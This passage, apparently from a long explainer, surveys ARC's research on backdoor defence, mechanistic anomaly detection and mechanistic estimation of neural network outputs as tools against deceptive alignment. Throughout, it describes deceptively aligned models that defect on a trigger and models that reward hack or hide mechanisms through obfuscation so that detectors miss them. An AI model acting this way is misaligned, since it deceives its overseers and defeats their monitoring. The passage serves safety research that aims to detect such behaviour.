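The proof in the paper's Appendix D gives the same answer. For trees with $s$ leaves and a permitted failure rate $\delta$, its test rejects when $2^{-\text{depth}} \leq \delta/s$, and the proof requires $\varepsilon$ to be strictly less than $\delta^2/s^2$. A depth limit of 20 corresponds to $\delta = 1{,}000/2^{20}$, which makes $\delta^2/s^2$ exactly $2^{-40}$. The example's $\varepsilon$ equals this bound, which the proof excludes, but the example still works because depths are whole numbers.

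Decision trees were already defendable by learning in this setting. Nobody seems to know whether a fast algorithm can learn them from uniformly random examples alone, but fast algorithms exist for a learner who can also get the output on any chosen input, and a defender who holds the tree can compute those outputs. However, these algorithms generally need the outputs on at least as many inputs as there are input bits, while the depth check evaluates the tree once, on the input in question.

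The proof relies on the bits being independent. Suppose bits 1 and 2 almost always differ, and compare a tree that outputs bit 1 with one that outputs the opposite of bit 2. The trees almost never disagree, yet all their leaves are at depth 1, so a rare disagreement no longer implies a deep leaf.

### Mechanistic defences and Read's formula

Christiano and colleagues call the depth check a *mechanistic* defence because it exploits how the tree computes its output. The voting defence instead uses the given function as a source of examples for training predictors. They think the depth check gives reason to suspect that defence is easier than learning for other classes too.

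The next class to try might be Boolean formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds into only one other gate. The analogue of an unusually deep leaf would be a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. A defender could run the formula on the suspicious input, note what each gate receives, and work out how often a random input would give that gate the same combination.

Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this idea. With four bits, and writing $ab$ for "$a$ and $b$" and $\vee$ for "or", the original and backdoored functions are

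$$f = x_4x_3, \qquad f^* = \big((x_1 \vee x_4x_2)\,x_2 \vee x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

The second formula expands to $x_1x_2x_3 \vee x_3x_4$. The extra term $x_1x_2x_3$ changes the output only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0, so the two functions differ only on the input 1110. The same construction works for $n$ bits, with the trigger $11\dots10$.

The backdoor is easy to find in the multiplied-out form, because the part that checks whether the first $n-1$ bits are all 1 is true on the trigger but on only one in $2^{n-1}$ random inputs (about one in a trillion for 41 bits). In Read's nested form, every gate receives every possible combination of inputs with probability at least $1/8$, however many bits there are. No single gate therefore behaves unusually on the trigger, and only the combination across gates is rare.

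Since the two forms are logically equivalent, a defender might do better by rewriting a formula before inspecting it. Christiano and colleagues mention this possibility but don't develop it. Their Question 7.1 asks whether, under reasonable hardness assumptions, polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Such circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, so a good enough rewriting method could help answer the question. Theorem 5.5 doesn't answer it, because its proof doesn't keep the obfuscated circuits shallow. No answer seems to have appeared by December 2026.

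### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

ARC is interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The original function $f$ represents a model that behaves cooperatively on every input, and $f^*$ represents a deceptively aligned one. The attacker represents the training process, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training distribution, and the trigger is an input from which the model infers that it is no longer in training. Detection at runtime makes sense in this setting because developers can monitor a model after deploying it.

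Nobody designs a deceptive model to have a backdoor, so treating training as an adversary is a worst-case assumption. But an adversary with no restrictions always wins, and any particular restriction may be unrealistic. The game restricts the adversary by drawing the trigger at random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on how the model reasons about its situation.

Theorem 4.1 initially seems encouraging under this comparison, because ARC argues that the tolerance would naturally be small. If a model has a billion parameters and a similar number of training examples, a deceptive model that misbehaved on one input in a million would do so about a thousand times during training, and training would tend to remove the behaviour. Any deception that survived would be rare enough for the theorem's defence to apply.

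ARC nevertheless doubts that the defence would work on a deceptive model. The vote relies on the trigger being random, but the inputs on which a deceptive model defects could be exactly the ones that mislead the predictors. The predictors are also trained from scratch, and if ordinary training produced a deceptive model the first time, it might do so again.

The paper describes the voting defence as a kind of regularization, which replaces a strange function with a similar but more normal one. This helps only if the normal function is the honest one. ARC worries that regularization may favour deception, because pursuing a goal strategically is a deeper and more general way to perform well than following many narrow rules.

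Mechanistic defences might avoid this problem. If a detector could recognise the mechanism by which a model works out whether it is in training, it wouldn't matter whether the trigger was random. There is little evidence so far that this can be done. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they lack examples of mechanistic defences, and recognising a language model's reasoning about its situation is a very large step from checking the depth of a leaf.

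Obfuscation is the other obstacle. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated program with a punctured key. But trained networks are already hard for people to read, so ARC considers it much more plausible that a model could hide a mechanism in a looser sense.

A weakness of the attack in Theorem 5.5 is that the attacker has to know the key $K$. A defender who also knew $K$ could compute the correct output on an input and compare it with the actual one. Developers can't ask a deceptive model for its key, but they can observe the whole process that produced the model. In an October 2024 talk on the paper, Jacob Hilton of ARC concluded that it might be productive to study the training data and the model during training, to see when a backdoor is inserted.

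This is an argument by analogy, and no theorem yet shows that watching training is enough. $K$ is a short string that gives the answer immediately, whereas a training run is an enormous record that someone would have to interpret. ARC suggested testing the idea with a version of the game in which the defender receives a record of the attacker's computation. Other versions it suggested would limit how much computation the attacker can use, or let the attacker choose the trigger as long as it satisfied some condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

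### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The more ambitious goal is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano and Xu described in 2022. It means flagging an input on which a model's output looks good for a different internal reason than usual. For example, if a model controls a building, the camera footage might look fine because nothing is wrong or because the model has tampered with the cameras.

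The defender in the backdoor game has a narrower task, which is to catch outputs that differ from the original function's. But the proof of Theorem 5.5 also contains an anomaly of the broader kind. On the trigger, the middle program $\tilde f$ gives the correct output by looking up a stored bit instead of computing the function. An efficient detector that reliably detected this from the obfuscated code would distinguish $\tilde f$ from $f$, which the obfuscator prevents. So if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method that has only the finished program can find every such anomaly. This leaves open whether a method could work on the networks that training produces, or with access to the training process.

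Recent experiments outside ARC are somewhat encouraging on the first of these. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) start from a small set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss changes on each trusted input and on the input under test. The test input has no label, so they use the model's own prediction as the label. If the model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The method flags a test input whose loss correlates only weakly with the losses on trusted inputs.

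They say this works because a hidden mechanism has to depend on weight changes that barely affect ordinary inputs, since otherwise it would damage normal performance and someone would notice. On image models, the method averaged a defence score of 0.93 out of 1 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time, including on models that attackers had trained to keep their internal activations looking normal.

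That disguise is much weaker than iO, and people planted the backdoors on purpose. Keenan and colleagues use backdoors as a test bed because researchers can't easily get models that became deceptive on their own, so it is not yet known whether the method would work on those. The method also needs trusted inputs, which would be hard to certify if a model behaved well on them for the wrong reasons.

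ARC has moved its attention elsewhere. ARC researcher Mike Winer described the current plan in a 2026 post for ARC, speaking only for himself. Researchers would monitor training, detect each piece of structure as it enters the weights, and pass it as advice to a mechanistic estimator of the model's behaviour. They would then use the estimator to predict how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower the predicted rate.

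Winer's reason for monitoring training is that an adversary could obfuscate a model's weights, which in the worst case would make analysing the finished model hopeless. The estimator could avoid this problem by incorporating each fact when the model learned it. For example, if a model discovered that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, an estimator with the same information would include the damage in its forecast, even if no person knew about it. Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice, and writes that continued failure to do so "will be a huge red flag".

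In this plan, mechanistic anomaly detection is an optional extra. Winer thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. Winer can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many colleagues remain optimistic. The work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models get a low loss.

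## Heuristic arguments and predicting a network's output without running it

The estimator in Winer's plan grew out of *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu. The paper is about heuristic arguments, which are structured but unproven arguments for an estimate. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument may need revision when someone points out new structure.

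Mathematicians use heuristic arguments for twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Near a large number $x$, about one number in $\ln x$ is prime. If $p$ and $p+2$ were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,250 twin pairs below a million. But they aren't independent. For example, if $p$ is odd, $p+2$ is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and the other primes raises the estimate to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

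The first estimate uses the presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until someone gives a reason to connect them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a general algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that would take a quantity and arguments about it and return a best guess. It would need a formal language for heuristic arguments. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, reports in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that nobody had created one, and that ARC had put the project aside to focus on neural networks.

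### Matching random sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. In 2025 ARC set the goal of doing at least as well, with the same amount of computation, by analysing the network's structure.

Knowing the structure helps most with rare events. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can multiply the three probabilities to get $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples in total, whereas finding a catastrophic output by sampling would take about $10^{18}$.

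Neyman, Lecomte and four colleagues turned the goal into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025). It states that every network architecture has an estimator $G$, and every choice of parameters $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$, that meet four conditions for any tolerance $\varepsilon$:

1. The explanation is no longer than the list of parameters, up to a constant factor.
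2. The estimator takes no longer than running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, again up to a constant factor.
3. Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the network's output. An average over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs has the same expected squared error.
4. The estimator is mechanistic.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. The full version therefore splits the network's input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, and the estimator has to predict the average over $x$ for a random $c$. The third condition becomes

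$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

where $M_\theta$ is the network. With enough possible contexts, a short explanation can't list all the answers.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version, "train and explain". In this version, an explaining algorithm runs in parallel with training and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. It builds up the explanation as training builds up the network, so nobody has to decipher a finished and possibly obfuscated model. If explaining took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

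### Why 100 identical outputs prove little

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the post illustrates it with an example. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits, and the only available explanation is a simple heuristic argument that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time.

A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, on the assumption that the 100 inputs are representative. A mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^n$, or about 0.0001 for 20 bits, because it counts the 100 outputs it has checked and keeps the original estimate of 0 for all the others. ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why, but the estimator can't return 1 without that explanation. The estimator may choose at random which inputs to check, as Winer points out in the 2026 post for ARC.

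ARC thinks this cautious method could compete with sampling because any prediction error too large to be chance must have a structural cause. Take a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output is 0.49, where a simple heuristic argument predicts 0.5. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The cause might be that the output depends only on the first 10 bits and happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation that identifies those 10 bits lets the estimator check every combination and get the exact answer.

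If the estimator had time to check only 512 combinations, it would count the rest as half ones and half zeros, and would do slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

### One unit, then two layers

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network that alternates matrix multiplications with a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU. Its smallest building block is a single ReLU unit. If the unit's input $Z$ follows a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output has an exact formula:

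$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)] = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

The output has a standard deviation of about 0.584, so an average of 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.058. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples.

If a network's inputs are independent standard Gaussians, each unit in the first hidden layer receives a weighted sum of Gaussians, which is itself Gaussian. The unit's mean output is therefore 0.399 times the length of its weight vector.

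In the second layer, the inputs are no longer Gaussian and may be related. Suppose a unit there computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two first-layer units that both have a mean of 0.399. If the first-layer units have identical weights, $a-b$ is always 0, and so is the result. If their weights are exact opposites, $a-b$ is a standard Gaussian and the average result is 0.399. If the two units depend on separate inputs, the average is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about 0.282. An estimator must therefore account for how $a$ and $b$ vary together as well as their means.

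Even that isn't enough. With separate inputs, $a-b$ has mean 0 and variance 0.682, and a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give an average of 0.329, which is 17% too high. The real distribution has a different shape because both units are off a quarter of the time, which makes $a-b$ exactly 0.

Cumulants are summary statistics that can capture this difference. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants of a Gaussian are zero, so nonzero values measure departures from a Gaussian. Including the fourth-order cumulant of $a-b$ lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, and further orders account for the rest. In a wide random network, each unit adds up hundreds of small terms, so its distribution is much closer to Gaussian and fewer orders are needed.

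### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022, estimates a network's average output by carrying these statistics from layer to layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, developed a version for MLPs with random weights. Lecomte is one of its four joint first authors. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order $K$:

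1. It starts from the inputs, each of which has variance 1. All their other cumulants are 0.
2. At each matrix multiplication, it updates the cumulants using the weights. This step adds no error, because the cumulants of weighted sums follow directly from those of the terms.
3. At each nonlinear function, it replaces the function with a series of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs, and uses the first few terms to estimate the new cumulants.
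4. After the last layer, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated mean outputs.

Higher orders are more accurate but require more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has a table of 65,536 variances and covariances, and its third-order table has nearly 17 million entries. For $K \geq 3$, a "factorized" version of the algorithm compresses the largest table, which saves a factor of about the network's width without changing the answer.

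The third step doesn't work well without a correction. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a network of width $n$, so the neglected terms with no repeated neuron shrink as the network gets wider. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink, so terms in which the same neuron appears more than once cause an error that remains however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues handle these terms separately by working with powers of each neuron's activation, and for odd $K$ they also track one extra number from the next order. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width. ARC says that the goal of beating sampling led to the discovery of these details.

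### When the method beats sampling

Running an MLP of width $n$ and fixed depth once takes about $n^2$ operations. Sampling needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$, so it takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations in total. Wu and colleagues proved that their basic algorithm matches this total and that their factorized algorithm takes only $n/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $n$ fewer.

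Ignoring constants, tracking cumulants to order $K = 3$ takes about as much computation as running the network on $n$ samples, but its squared error is about $1/n^3$, compared with about $1/n$ for sampling.

Both results assume that the weights are independent Gaussians with variance $2/n$, that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows, and that the activation functions are polynomials. The faster result also requires $\varepsilon^2$ to shrink at least as fast as $1/n^2$, though no faster than some power of $1/n$. The error is an average over random networks, so the error on a particular network could be larger. ReLU is not a polynomial, but the authors believe they could extend the proof to cover it.

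Their experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256. They ran each network on about 17 billion samples to get a reference answer. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorized algorithm was about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With 4 hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times better. With 8 hidden layers and $K = 4$, the highest order they tried, it did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

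These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to the lack of serious effort to optimise them for hardware.

The rare-event test matters most for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a probability. At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, the factorized algorithm with $K = 3$ used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much computation does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower.

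### From random networks to safer training

These estimates change smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient descent can use them directly. ARC calls training on such estimates mechanistic training. Ordinary training may never sample a rare but disastrous event, in which case it won't train the model to avoid it. A mechanistic estimate could still include the event's probability. ARC argues that good estimates for the most advanced models should make it possible to catch deceptive alignment during training, even if the model behaved well on every training input.

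The only demonstration of such training so far is small. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. They suggest this may be because the guarantees only cover random networks, and the smaller network stops being random as it learns.

This is also the main problem with the safety claim. Cumulant propagation assumes that low-order statistics matter most, but training can make particular high-order ones important. The advice ARC hopes to gather during training would have to include information about which ones. ARC compares the task to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and each update of the advice is the inductive step, which nobody has worked out yet.

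Older experiments on trained models were less successful. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described tests on language models with one to four layers, where methods that used the model's internals beat plain sampling. However, Matolcsi points out in *Low Probability Estimation* that the method based on the presumption of independence did worse than importance sampling, which tries more of the inputs likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for the oversampling.

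Even tiny trained networks can be hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. In this work, by several other ARC researchers and collaborators with comments from Lecomte, explaining a model means mechanistically estimating its accuracy.

The researchers fully explained a 10-parameter model that handles lists of two numbers. They divided its possible inputs into a few regions, worked out the output in each, and calculated that the model should err on about one list in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. For a 32-parameter model, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

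The same approach fails for a 432-parameter model that handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, because there are too many regions to check. The researchers worked out what several of its 16 hidden neurons compute. One, for example, approximately holds the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. But most of the other neurons have dense connections, and the small errors in each approximation add up. ARC says that matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models would be "a major research breakthrough". In a 2026 reply to comments on *Returning to ARC*, ARC said that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be a huge milestone.

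### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi was very sceptical of ARC's plan when leaving the organisation, though ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts about it to its readers. Matolcsi's main worry is about facts that a model picks up from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text usually does, and nothing inside the model explains why. An explanation of the model has to include some such facts without giving a reason for them. But if it also included "the model behaves nicely when asked to" without giving a reason, it would be useless for detecting deception.

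A related problem is how to divide a limited budget for finding explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without connecting the two facts. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its budget working out that gravity explains both, before it reached anything relevant to deception.

A commenter who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had become clearer. ARC now wants to explain every learned computation in a model, and to accept facts without explanation only if they are about the data. It would prefer the simplest facts, whereas "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. The explanation would cover the whole model, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer. ARC would therefore no longer have to decide which computations to explain, but it would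 still have to choose which facts about the data to model.

This answers the first objection better than the second. It gives a reason to treat "Obama" and good behaviour differently. But it removes most of the budget problem only if ARC can explain everything, which it can't yet do for a model with 432 parameters.

Matolcsi also doubts that estimating rare events could stop a scheming model. In an example that Matolcsi credits to Christiano, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. A test distribution chosen in advance would produce those factors with only astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the danger would be too small to influence training. The rare-event results for random networks came after this criticism and improve on the evidence Matolcsi had, but they don't address this case.

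### A contest and a forecast

Random networks aren't a solved problem either, because cumulant propagation breaks down as they get deeper. In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods. According to AIcrowd, entrants write an algorithm that receives a random network's weights and predicts its average activations within a fixed limit on computation. They can use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expects the best possible one to be mechanistic.

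The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers, and Phase 1 raised the depth to 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*. The added depth makes the task much harder for cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. For $K = 3$, going from 8 layers to 32 multiplies this bound by 64. Final submissions closed on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. No final results seem to have appeared by early December.

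Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete. The goals are to automatically and efficiently find explanations of models trained on real-world data, and to use these explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. Matolcsi recalled that ARC's researchers usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, which he thought was much too high.

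In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes two bets behind the plan. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which Christiano gives less than even odds. Including smaller benefits, Christiano estimates that ARC's next few years of work might reduce a 20% risk of AI takeover to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
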